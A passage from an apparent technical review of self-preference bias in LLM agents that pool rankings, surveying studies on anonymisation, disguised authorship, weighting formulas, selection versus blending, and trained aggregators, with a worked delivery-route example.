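An observer can separate recomputation from familiarity by deleting CAEBD and checking whether the final ranking still moves toward it and away from all three peers' rankings. A leader that only recognises a familiar order can't choose one that isn't there. The observer can also replace the routes' names with codes and withhold the notes about them. The leader then has nothing to solve, so it should pool more evenly if recomputation was causing the lean. If the leader still leans on CAEBD when the coded version remains in its earlier turn, commitment is the better explanation.

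### Reasons for only one of the rankings

A leader that receives only the peers' rankings can reread its own reasons but not theirs, and it may act as if the peers had none. Ko and colleagues found that a longer argument from a single peer misled an agent more, which suggests that the amount of supporting text matters.

No experiment has tested this directly in a pooling leader, and two of the experiments above show that the bias can occur without unequal access to reasons. Gemma held on to a visible answer when neither side had given any reasons. Pokharel and Dantu's agents saw explanations for both rankings and still returned to their own anchors. Unequal access could still add to the bias in systems that pass on only the peers' rankings.

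This explanation predicts that removing the leader's reasons, or adding the peers', will lower the self-weight while CAEBD stays in the leader's own turn. Adding the peers' reasons also gives the leader more to read in favour of the peers, so the observer should include one version with reasons of equal length for all four rankings and another with no reasons.

### The role

The word "leader" may suggest an agent whose job is to decide, which would weaken an instruction to average. The CONCAT prompt calls its aggregator "the top decision-maker", although it also describes it as good at summarising other people's opinions. The best evidence that such words matter comes from Choi and colleagues, whose agents seemed to hold their positions when given titles.

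Other evidence suggests that titles don't have a simple effect. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026), three agents discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one version, the prompt called one agent the instructor and the others students, but gave all three the same information. The instructor took only 14.5% of the turns, well below an equal share of one third.

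When the instructor started with the right answer, the group's score fell by 0.295 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.096 when the instructor started out wrong. Part of that difference is expected, because a group that starts well has more to lose. But groups without titles had improved on average, so the titles didn't help instructors defend correct answers. The groups used gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their instructors had no final say, so the result doesn't rule out that a title affects a leader that issues the ranking alone.

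The leader role is the easiest explanation to isolate, by comparing a leader with an ordinary member, as proposed earlier. The other five explanations predict that an agent will give its own ranking the same weight in either role, as long as the prior ranking, the reasons and their positions stay the same.

### How people treat advice

People also tend to favour their own judgement, which research on advice-taking calls egocentric discounting. In these studies, a "judge" usually makes an estimate, receives one from an adviser and then gives a final answer. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main finding, that judges favour their own opinion even when the advice is good, though less so when they consider the adviser an expert. In the experiments it cites, advice moved people's estimates almost half of the way to the adviser's when they thought the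 advice was perfect, about 30% when they thought it was average and 10% when they thought it was bad. These correspond to self-weights of about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Liu and Sinchaisri add that discounting varies with the judge's prior knowledge and uncertainty, and with the stakes.

Such averages may hide two kinds of behaviour. Sergeeva and colleagues mention evidence that people often either keep their own estimate or switch entirely to the adviser's, and the same could be true of a leader. A leader that returned its own ranking in six tasks out of ten and its peers' in the other four would have an average self-weight of about 0.6 without ever combining the rankings, so an observer should look at the spread of the weights as well as their average.

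A common explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. That would make discounting fairly sensible, since an opinion is easier to trust when its reasons are known. A competing explanation is that people think they are better judges than others, whatever reasons they see.

In their own experiment, Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 people to rate ten health claims, then showed them an AI system's verdict, which was wrong half the time. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a good or a poor argument for it. More than half moved toward a bare verdict. The type of argument also mattered, but often less than receiving a verdict at all. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification (2025)* reports a similar pattern for moral questions. So people can change their minds without seeing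 an adviser's reasons. Neither result settles why they discount advice from other people, because they may treat an AI system differently.

Research on pairs has found what looks like the opposite tendency. Tak and colleagues describe "equality bias", in which the more reliable member of a pair gives the partner's opinion too much weight. They cite experiments in which this bias made pairs in several cultures less accurate.

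Equal weights can also hide self-bias. Suppose two judges make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the better judge and 4 for the worse one. The better judge's own judgment warrants a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the worse judge's warrants 0.2. If both give their own judgment a weight of 0.5, the better judge trusts the partner too much and the worse judge is biased toward themselves. A leader that always averages would likewise give its own ranking too little weight in some groups and too much in others.

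Models don't necessarily discount advice as people do. Tak and colleagues compared their agents with 500 recorded human discussions of similar puzzles, fitting separate weights for an agent's latest answer, its peers' answers and its initial answer. The models followed their peers more closely than the people did, although the initial answer kept some influence in both.

The explanation about access to reasons also works differently for a model. A person remembers reasons that nobody else can see, whereas a leader starting in a fresh context has only the text the program gives it and whatever it can work out again. A designer can give the leader the peers' reasons or take away its own, which no experimenter can fully do with a human judge. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned attachment from human-written text. That is possible, but their experiment measured the bias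 without testing where it came from.

### When leaning on its own ranking is reasonable

A leader often doesn't know how good its peers are. It can check its own reasoning for mistakes, but it may know nothing about the peers except that they disagree with it. It could then be sensible for the leader to give its own ranking some extra weight.

To see how much, say that the leader's error variance is 1. As far as it knows, its three peers are equally likely to be as good as it is, which would give their average an error variance of 1/3, or much worse, which would give 3. The expected value is 5/3, and since the leader has to choose a weight without knowing which case it is in, the best choice is

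(5/3) / (5/3 + 1) = 0.625.

An observer who knows that the peers are good will calculate a warranted weight of 0.25 and find self-bias, even though the leader made the best use of what it knew. With bad peers, the warranted weight would be 0.75 and the leader would trust itself too little. If its guess about peers is right on average, the two errors balance out over many groups. An observer who tests the leader only with good peers would mistake its caution for bias.

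This defence is weaker when the peers are copies of the leader's own model with the same information and the prompt states this, because the leader then has no reason to expect them to be worse. It also can't explain the latitude experiment. Gemma had the adviser's stated accuracy whether or not its own first answer was visible, yet it changed its answer much less often when it could see that first answer.

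A leader may also be bad at checking its own reasoning. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested were worst at spotting broken patches when they had written the patches themselves and the patches were presented as theirs. The paper also cites a study in which models corrected errors in other people's text but missed identical errors in their own. And a check helps only if the leader acts on it, which the models in Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles rarely did. A rejection had the most influence where the check took the least work. It takes less work to check whether a note mentions roadworks than to check an argument about how several delays add up.

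Telling the leader how accurate each agent has been on past tasks would test whether it favors its own ranking because it doesn't know how reliable its peers are. A leader that was only being cautious should lower its self-weight to about 0.25 once it learns that its peers are as accurate as it is and make independent errors. If it still gives its own ranking a weight of 0.6, there must be another reason.

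## Which changes to the prompt have been tried?

The simplest way to stop a leader from favouring its own ranking is to hide which ranking is its own. Researchers have tested this change, called anonymisation, in debates and votes among agents of equal standing. They have also tried disguising the text that a model judges and changing how the model must reach its verdict. Other remedies, such as warning the leader about self-bias, are easy to add to a prompt but have less evidence to support them.

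### Hiding who wrote what

To anonymise the prior rankings, including the leader's own, a program would collect them and strip out names, titles and phrases such as "your previous answer". It would then shuffle the rankings into a new order for each run, number them, paste the list into a fresh context and ask the leader for the pooled ranking. Without the fresh context, the leader's ranking would still be in one of its own earlier turns, where models judge their work more leniently.

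In debates between copies of one model, Choi and colleagues tested a prompt that called the two answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

In their Bayesian model, an agent that can't tell the answers apart has to give both the same weight. The two weights then cancel out, and only the agent's prior beliefs remain:

conformity − obstinacy = (belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) / total belief.

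Between copies of the same model, neither answer has an advantage on average, so the gap should be close to zero. The measurements roughly match this. The average size of the gap fell from 0.23 to 0.07 across the five models and four benchmarks, and from 0.61 to 0.02 for Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions.

However, the labels had usually pushed agents toward their peers' answers, so anonymisation mostly reduced deference and made agents keep their own answers more often. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its own answer in 39% of disagreements about medicine with labels and 55% without them. A leader with the same tendency would have a higher self-weight after anonymisation. Mistral 7B showed the clearest self-bias, on maths. Its gap shrank from −0.30 to −0.16, so about half of its lean toward its own answer remained when nothing in the prompt identified that answer.

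Anonymisation barely changed accuracy. Choi and colleagues prove that their model predicts this when all the agents are equally good, but the proof doesn't account for whether an agent can recognise better reasoning. The proof also covers only single answers, so anonymisation could still make a leader that averages rankings more accurate if it brought the leader's self-weight closer to the warranted weight.

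Anonymising the agents did change the kinds of mistakes they made. On medical questions, anonymised Qwen2.5 32B agents were 64% less likely to replace a correct answer with a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to replace a wrong answer with a peer's correct one.

Anonymisation also hides which peer is the expert. When Qwen2.5 7B agents had personas, it reduced the rate at which they followed a doctor to 35% and an assistant to 43%, a drop of one third in each case. This did no obvious harm because the doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate, but a leader with one outstanding peer would lose useful information. A program could avoid this by replacing the name on each ranking with a track record, such as the agent's average L1 error on past tasks.

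Even perfect anonymisation doesn't guarantee a self-weight of one quarter. In the roadworks example, the leader puts route B first and its three peers put A first. Suppose the leader starts with 6 units of belief in B and 2 in A, and each anonymous ranking adds 1 unit to its first choice:

B = 6 + 1 = 7, and A = 2 + 3 = 5.

With the label hidden, the leader still names B in 7/12 (58%) of runs. If a label had made the leader's own ranking count for 3 units, it would have named B in 9/14 (64%). Hiding the label therefore reduces the lean toward B by only six percentage points. The rest comes from the leader's existing views, which it can apply to any ranking that fits them.

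### Putting the names back

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared votes on answers with and without the models' names. Four agents, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered graduate-level science questions and then voted for the best answer, which could be their own. By default, labels such as "agent1" hid which model had written each answer. In a second version, the agents saw the models' names.

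With names visible, three of the four agents voted for themselves more often. GPT-5's self-vote rate rose the most, from 81.0% to 88.4%. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions, and ties in which at least two agents had voted for themselves rose from 22 to 43.

The 81% under anonymous labels may not be evidence of strong self-bias. GPT-5 answered 84.8% of these questions correctly when it worked alone, so its own answer was usually a good choice. The agents also voted for an author rather than for option A or B, so two agents that had both chosen A could each vote for themselves without affecting which option won.

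The increase in self-votes is better evidence of self-bias, because showing names doesn't improve the answers. But names also let agents judge an answer by its model's reputation. The group selected GPT-5's answer on 40.9% of questions with names and 29.8% without, and some of the extra support may have come from other agents that considered GPT-5 a strong model. Tian and colleagues compared voting behaviour in the two versions but not accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra self-votes made the group less accurate.

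In a separate test, the agents could see the votes already cast and the reasons for them. The answer that received the first vote then won on 67.8% of questions, up from 54.1%. Some agents cited the majority when they explained their votes. A leader should therefore receive its peers' rankings all at once, and each peer should write its ranking before it sees anyone else's, so that their agreement is independent evidence.

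The winning agent in this system also wrote the final answer after reading all the other answers, which made it a kind of leader. Tian and colleagues didn't measure how much it changed its own answer at that stage.

### Disguising the text

A model can sometimes recognise its own writing without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this by changing a few words. Each judge read a long story or article, a question about it, and two answers with reasons, one of which the judge had written. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

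A different model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. When the judge's answer was wrong and the other was correct, Mistral Small 24B picked the correct answer 33.5% of the time after the edit, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2 did so 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%. The edits changed the judges' choices more when the edited answer was their own than when both answers came from other models. This suggests that the edits worked mainly by disguising the author, not by making the answer worse. The judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

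Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the remaining differences in style by having each judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. This made the judges favour their own wrong answers more. The researchers think that when style no longer separated the answers, the judges chose the one they agreed with.

A bare ranking such as BCDEA has no words to replace, so a leader that recognises it must be recognising the order itself, which a program can't disguise without changing the ranking. The program can rename the items, using the same codes in every ranking. The leader then can't compare the order with its own opinion of the routes, but it also can't use anything it knows about them, so renaming only makes sense when the prompt fixes the pooling rule. The program can replace words with synonyms when it passes on the agents' reasons as well as their rankings.

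It's also unclear how much self-preference there was to remove. A judge that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, and will then often back a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control.

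They included the reading test that Mahbub and Feng had used. On average, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% probability of being the better answer, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave less support to their own wrong answers than to other models'. Some self-preference remained, with Llama 3.3 70B showing an excess of 23 points on a broad test of knowledge. The larger models tended to show more self-preference, though all of these models are old.

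Hiding authorship can only remove the part of a leader's error that depends on authorship. To measure that part, an observer could replace the leader's prior ranking with another agent's ranking that has the same L1 error. If the final rankings are just as bad, better anonymisation won't help.

### Judging one aspect at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, changed how the judge reaches its verdict. To find pairs of answers that were about equally good, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten and kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw a pair in both orders, and its own answer counted as a win only if the judge chose it both times. To correct for some judges being more decisive than others, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the judge chose a designated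 answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its self-preference was −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight clearly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three did neither. The result depends on the two scoring models being right about which answers are equally good. Their scores correlated at 0.66, so they often ranked answers differently.

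Yang and colleagues then had four of the models that favoured themselves pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), with the majority deciding the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression but is less likely to settle five specific questions. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but the drop was 69.9% for LongCat and averaged less than 20% for the other three.

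Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference less reliably. In this study it sometimes increased self-preference slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed effects, with increases in some Qwen models. Only telling a leader to think carefully before pooling may therefore do little about self-bias.

A leader could break the task into smaller decisions, even though rankings have no depth or clarity to compare. For each of the ten pairs of routes, it could count how many of the four rankings put one above the other. This gives the leader less room to rely on an overall impression, and anyone can check the counts. But counting pairs commits the leader to pairwise majorities, as in Kemeny's rule, so it would be the wrong procedure for a leader told to average positions.

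### Telling the leader what to do

A prompt can also address self-bias directly, most precisely by stating the weights, for example "give all four rankings equal weight". Current models followed a stated rule perfectly when Du asked them to combine two users' ratings, but they had no ratings of their own in that test. Compliance may be worse when a model has its own ranking, or when the rule is unusual. The survival teams didn't fully comply when told to adopt their expert's ranking.

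The prompt can give rankings unequal weights without identifying which agent wrote each one. For example, if the leader's ranking should get a weight of 0.4 and each peer's 0.2, the program can instruct the leader to count Ranking 3 twice without revealing that Ranking 3 is its own.

A warning such as "don't favour your own ranking" is riskier because it doesn't specify how much the leader should adjust. If the warranted self-weight is 0.25, the warning might help a leader at 0.6, but it could make a leader already at 0.25 undervalue its own ranking. Nine of Yang and colleagues' 20 models already favoured other models' answers, and a warning could make that worse. The leader also has to be told which ranking is its own, which works against anonymisation.

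Asking the leader to state the case for each peer's ranking before pooling the rankings would make it consider reasons it might otherwise skip. If the peers gave no reasons, though, the leader would have to invent them, and it might invent weak ones for rankings it disagrees with. In Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment, judges also favoured their own wrong answers more after restating the rival's. For both reasons, giving the leader the peers' own words seems safer.

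An easy change to try is describing the role neutrally, with "combine these rankings" in place of "you are the leader and make the final decision". The earlier experiments with titles and personas suggest that such wording matters, but they didn't involve pooling.

| Change to the prompt | Evidence | Works on a bare ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names and shuffle | Tested in debates; names also tested in votes | Yes |
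| Hide earlier votes | Tested in votes | Yes |
| Replace words with synonyms | Tested in judging texts | No, only on reasons |
| Decide one aspect at a time | Tested in judging texts | Yes, as counts for each pair of items |
| State the pooling rule | Tested in pooling other people's ratings | Yes |
| Warn against self-bias | Proposed | Yes, but it reveals authorship |
| State each peer's case | Proposed | No, it needs the peers' reasons |
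| Describe the role neutrally | Proposed for pooling; titles tested in discussion | Yes |

Several of these changes fit into one short prompt. The following is an illustration, not a prompt from any of the studies, and it uses the rankings from the roadworks example:

> Here are four rankings, in random order, of the same five delivery routes. Each ranking lists the fastest route first.
>
> Ranking 1: A, B, D, C, E
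> Ranking 2: B, C, D, E, A
> Ranking 3: A, B, C, E, D
> Ranking 4: A, B, C, D, E
>
> For each route, add up its positions in the four rankings. Then list the routes from the lowest total to the highest, with ties in alphabetical order. Give every ranking equal weight and do not judge the routes yourself. Return the totals and the final ranking.

The correct totals are 8 for A, 7 for B, 12 for C, 15 for D and 18 for E, so the leader should return the Borda ranking, BACDE. If it returns a different ranking, having asked for the totals makes the error easy to locate. If the totals are right but the final ranking is BCDEA, the leader did not sort by them. If A's total is too high, the error came before the sorting step.

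This prompt suits a designer who wants an average, but not one who wants the most accurate ranking, because the leader isn't allowed to use information such as a peer's news that the roadworks ended on Friday. A designer who wants accuracy would have to include the reasons behind the rankings and let the leader judge them, which also gives the leader more opportunity to favour its own ranking.

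## Which changes to the system have been tried?

If a leader only adds up positions in its peers' rankings, a program can do the same job faster and with less room for error. One way to remove self-bias is therefore to have a program pool the rankings instead. Other changes keep an agent as leader but alter which agent leads, what it may return or how it learns to pool.

### Pooling with a formula

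When a program computes the Borda count, no agent chooses the weights. An agent may be attached to its earlier choice or find its own ranking familiar, but it can't act on either once it has submitted the ranking.

Equal weights are wasteful if some agents are much more accurate than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, worked out the best weights for agents that each choose one of *K* answers. An agent that is right with probability *x* should get

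weight = ln[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)],

which is zero for an agent that guesses at random.

Suppose a leader and three peers only have to decide whether route A is faster than route B. If the leader is right 90% of the time and each peer 70%, the leader's weight is 2.20 and each peer's is 0.85. Three peers who agree outweigh the leader by 2.54 to 2.20, but two peers cannot. A leader that was right 95% of the time would have a weight of 2.94 and should overrule all three.

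Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate on average than this one, as long as the agents make their mistakes independently. When all the agents are equally accurate, the rule becomes a majority vote.

Ai and colleagues measure accuracy without an answer key, using how the agents' answers correlate over many questions. The route example shows why this can work. The leader agrees with each peer on 66% of questions, and any two peers agree on 58%. If every agent does better than chance, only accuracies of 90% for the leader and 70% for the peers fit these figures.

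That calculation would be wrong if the agents shared mistakes. Two peers that run on the same model and always give the same answer would seem never to be wrong, and the leader would seem to be right only 66% of the time. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to agents with dependent errors, but a designer who uses several copies of one model should still check the estimates on some tasks with known answers.

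Ai and colleagues' rules beat majority voting on two standard benchmarks and on data from a maternal health programme. They also examined the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that more agents gave than their peers' answers would predict. In human crowds, this rule can find the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Ai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the correct answer's average lead is no larger under this rule than under majority voting. They suggest that language models have fewer shared misconceptions of the kind the rule corrects than people do, which seems doubtful for copies of one model.

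All of this applies to single answers. To produce a full ranking, a program could apply the weights to each pair of routes and then use Kemeny's rule to find the order that fits best.

The main drawback of a formula is that it leaves out reasons, such as a peer's news that the roadworks had ended. The agents could read one another's reasons and revise their rankings before the program pools them, but this takes another round and lets a persuasive leader influence the result through its peers.

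### Leaving out self-assessments

When models rank one another's answers, a designer can delete each model's ranking of its own answer. Gao and colleagues tested this with their six models on three sets of questions. The models' rankings of their own answers differed from their peers' rankings of those answers by 0.47 places on average, and were higher in 16 of 18 cases.

Gao and colleagues then pooled the rankings by Kemeny's rule, with and without the self-placements. Leaving out the self-placements moved a model by only 0.11 places on average, and both versions matched human preferences about equally well. The researchers credit the pooling rule with containing the bias, but each model supplied only one of the six rankings, so a plain average would also have shrunk the 0.47-place gap to about 0.08 places.

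Small differences can still decide which model comes first. On the maths questions, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet when self-placements counted, with an average position of 2.25 against 2.37. When self-placements were excluded, Claude led with 2.33 against GPT-4o's 2.51.

An agent can also favour itself without assessing itself, by marking down its rivals. Suppose four models score one another out of ten, and each model's result is the average of its peers' three scores. Model X averages 7.0, and model Y averages 7.5, including an 8 from X. If X gives Y a 5 instead, Y drops to 6.5 and X moves ahead.

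A judge can gain an advantage over its rivals without any strategy. A model that finds answers unlike its own implausible will give low scores to rivals that disagree with it. Strictness can have a similar effect when self-scores don't count, because a strict judge lowers every model's score except its own. *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, score one another's answers, and counted no self-scores. If one of the 12 gave every answer 1.1 points less than the other judges did, each of its rivals would lose 0.1 points and it would lose nothing. The real judges differed markedly in strictness, and the stricter ones tended to receive higher scores (*r* = 0.685). This is weak evidence, because there were only 12 models and stronger models may simply be stricter.

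Excluding self-scores still seems wise. On 264 questions about common misconceptions, models' accuracy correlated more strongly with the scores they received from peers (*r* = 0.904) than with the scores they gave themselves (*r* = 0.538). A program could therefore use peers' scores to set the weights in a formula when the agents have no track record. But judging takes much longer than answering. In the main experiment, the models answered 420 questions in about 35 minutes, and judging the answers under three sets of conditions took 9.4 hours.

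When agents rank outside options, such as delivery routes, none of the options belongs to the leader, so its ranking contains no self-placement to delete. The nearest equivalent is to leave out the leader's whole ranking, which sets its self-weight to 0. In a group of four equally good, independent agents, this raises the error variance from 0.25 to 0.33, while a self-weight of 0.6 raises it to 0.41. Ignoring a strongly biased leader's ranking can therefore be better than letting the leader pool the rankings.

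### A leader with no ranking of its own

Another option is to give the pooling to an agent that hasn't ranked the routes. It has no earlier answer to defend, no choice to feel attached to and no private reasons, so three of the explanations for self-bias don't apply. This requires either adding an agent or giving up the leader's own ranking.

The agent's judgement can still affect the result. If it runs on the same model as one of the peers, that peer's ranking will look familiar to it. The agent may also solve the task again itself, and *How to Train a Leader* gives some evidence of this. The paper's leader read three peers' answers but had not written one of its own. After training, it sometimes gave the right answer when all three peers were wrong, so the answer must have come at least partly from its own reasoning.

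That was useful because those tasks rewarded correct answers, but it would be a failure if the agent were told to average the peers' rankings. A designer who wants an average could run the pooling agent on a different model from the peers' and replace the routes' names with codes.

### Selecting one ranking instead of blending them

A leader could also return the best ranking unchanged. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared selecting one response with blending several on 42 tasks, from debugging software to writing a policy on organ allocation. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a response. In one version, a panel of three other models compared the responses in pairs and selected one. In another, Claude Sonnet wrote a new response that blended all three responses.

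Judges then compared each result with a response Claude Opus had written alone. A win rate of 0.5 means the result was as good as that response.

| How the system chose its response | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| The panel selected one of three models' responses | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| The three models voted for one of their responses | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet blended the three responses | 0.18 | 0.31 |
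| The panel selected one of three Claude Opus responses | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The original judges were the same models that had selected the winning responses, so they were partly judging their own choices. The independent judges, which give a fairer comparison, still preferred selection by a wide margin. They also called more than half of the comparisons ties, which pulls the win rates toward 0.5.

Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let *s* be the selector's skill, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always finding the best response. Then

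expected quality = *s* × best response + (1 − *s*) × average response.

Suppose the three responses average 6 out of 10, the best of them averages 8, and the strongest model working alone averages 7. The selector then needs a skill above 0.5 for the group to outperform the strongest model alone. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated the actual threshold at 0.57. They assign blending a skill of about zero because it mixes the best response with the others.

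Three models did the selecting and only one did the blending, so part of the gap may come from Claude Sonnet's writing or from the advantage of having a panel.

The vote is closer to the case of a leader with its own ranking, since each model could vote for its own response. If all three had always done so, every vote would have tied and the program would have picked a response at random. Self-preference could therefore explain why voting didn't improve the win rate, but so could poor judgement.

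Blending is much less harmful for rankings than for essays. Parts of different essays may not fit together, but an average of several rankings is still a usable ranking, and averaging cancels some of their errors. With four equally good, independent agents, the average has a quarter of the error variance of a ranking picked at random. An agent that selects one ranking has to choose well to match that.

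Selection also forces the self-weight to be either 0 or 1. In the roadworks example, a self-biased leader would return its own ranking, BCDEA, with every mistake in it. Familiarity and attachment can influence which ranking a leader selects as easily as they influence a blend, so selection doesn't address the causes of self-bias. It does make the bias easier to detect, because an observer can compare how often the leader selects its own ranking with how often that ranking is the best.

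### Choosing a leader that is good at combining

The model that answers questions best on its own isn't always the best at combining other models' answers. In *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried six open models as the aggregator, which does this combining. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 78% alone and Llama 3.3 70B scored 70%, but Llama did about 4 points better than Qwen as the aggregator.

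Llama also followed instructions better, scoring 90% against 84% on a separate test. Tang and colleagues recommend choosing an aggregator for that skill. This would make sense if strong solvers tend to redo the task instead of combining answers, but the experiment measured only accuracy, not how the models reached their answers.

Qwen may also have done worse because it writes long chains of reasoning and the main experiments cut off every output at 8,192 tokens (pieces of words). When Tang and colleagues raised the limit, Qwen's own score on a programming benchmark rose from 33% to 64%. Its score on MMLU-Pro didn't change, so the limit explains the reversal only if combining answers took more reasoning than solving the questions alone. In the tests with the higher limit, they switched to QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, for combining code.

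The best aggregator therefore seems to depend on the task. A designer can test candidates by giving each one the same sets of rankings, for which the correct orders are known, and comparing the L1 errors of the results. This requires little beyond the test runs, and it would also show each candidate's self-weight if the sets included its own prior ranking.

### Training the leader to combine answers

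*How to Train a Leader* used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat its successful attempts. Three peers (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) each wrote four answers to every training question. A program then built four prompts per question, each with one answer from each peer. The leader, another copy of Qwen2.5 7B, made several attempts at each prompt and earned a point for every correct answer, plus a reward for using the right format. Training reinforced the attempts that did better than the leader's average on that prompt.

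The researchers left out questions on which at least 75% of the peers' answers were right, because those questions give a leader little practice in resolving disagreements. Before the reinforcement learning, they also trained the leader on examples of reasoning that starts with a mistake and then corrects it, which added one or two points to its accuracy.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and competition mathematics (MATH).

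| System | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 73.4 | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Untrained leader with its team | 73.1 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Trained leader alone | 75.7 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained leader with its team | 78.2 | 88.2 | 76.2 |
| Leader trained to adopt one peer's answer | 75.0 | 77.5 | 72.0 |

Much of the improvement came from the leader getting better at answering the questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, the trained leader alone scored nine points more than the untrained leader with a team. Adding the team raised the trained leader's scores by another 2.5 to 3.3 points, and part of that gain may be due to the team's five rounds of discussion.

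Training a model only to solve questions did not make it a good leader. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model scored 79.1% working alone and 78.3% leading a team. This supports Tang and colleagues' finding that solving and combining are different skills.

The researchers also varied what the trained leader saw. It usually did best with both the peers' reasoning and their final answers. When it saw only one, reasoning was usually more useful, but answers were better on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers suggest that seeing reasoning without an answer encourages the leader to check the work itself, which also gives its own judgement more influence. A leader told to average can't work from reasoning alone, because it needs the peers' rankings.

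The training rewarded accuracy, so it should have pushed the leader toward the warranted weight rather than an equal share. Nobody measured the self-weight, and the leader had no earlier answer to overweight. A designer could train against self-bias directly by including the leader's prior ranking in each prompt and rewarding the leader for a low L1 error.

A leader trained in this way would learn how much to rely on the peers it trained with. *How to Train a Leader* trained a separate leader for each team it tested. If a designer later replaced good peers with bad ones, the leader would probably rely on the new peers too much until it had more training.

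Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, in *AgentCDM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a procedure for human analysts called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The decider lists the possible answers and collects evidence from the other agents' responses. It marks each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each answer, then reviews its marks for bias. It provisionally chooses the answer with the least evidence against it and looks for ways that choice could be wrong.

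In the route example, the roadworks would count against route A being the fastest until the leader read that they had ended on Friday. The procedure mainly targets attachment, because it makes the leader look for evidence against every option, including its favourite. It needs reasons and can do little with four rankings alone.

Zhao and colleagues first rewarded the model for correct answers, the right format and closely following the procedure. They then replaced the strict check with a looser measure of similarity and gradually swapped the full instructions for a shorter version. They report that removing the instructions all at once made training collapse.

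The table gives accuracy on MMLU. In each row, five responses from the named model went to a decider or a Borda count.

| Model that answered | One agent alone | Decider without the procedure | Borda count | Reasoning model with the procedure | AgentCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.4 | 50.9 | 61.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 67.0 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
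| Qwen2 72B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 77.2 | 78.1 |

With Mistral's answers, a decider with no procedure did worse than a single agent and scored ten points below the Borda count. AgentCDM did far better than both. But a general reasoning model of the same size, given the same instructions and none of the special training, came within two points of AgentCDM in every row and beat it in one.

AgentCDM may also have solved many of the questions itself. Its accuracy varied by only about 5 points across the four rows, while the accuracy of the agents that supplied the answers varied by 9. To find out how much it relied on those answers, researchers would need to compare these scores with AgentCDM's accuracy when it is given none.

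### Giving every agent the same role

If being called the leader or having the final say makes an agent favor its own ranking, a designer can remove the leader role. *How to Train a Leader* also tested debates between equal agents. When all the debaters used the same model, they scored 75.9% on MMLU, 79.9% on BIG-Bench Hard and 72.0% on MATH, beating the untrained leader on all three. Debaters using different models beat that leader on two tests but scored only 65.3% on MATH. Agents in a debate also exchange information differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leader role.

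Equal roles could cancel self-bias even if every agent has it. Suppose each of the four route agents pools all four rankings, giving its own a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.133. A program then averages the four results. Each prior ranking's share is

(0.6 + 3 × 0.133) / 4 = 0.25,

which is an equal share, apart from rounding. This requires four agents to do the pooling instead of one. If they have only bare rankings to read, the program might as well average the prior rankings directly, but the extra work may be worthwhile if the agents can learn from one another's reasons.

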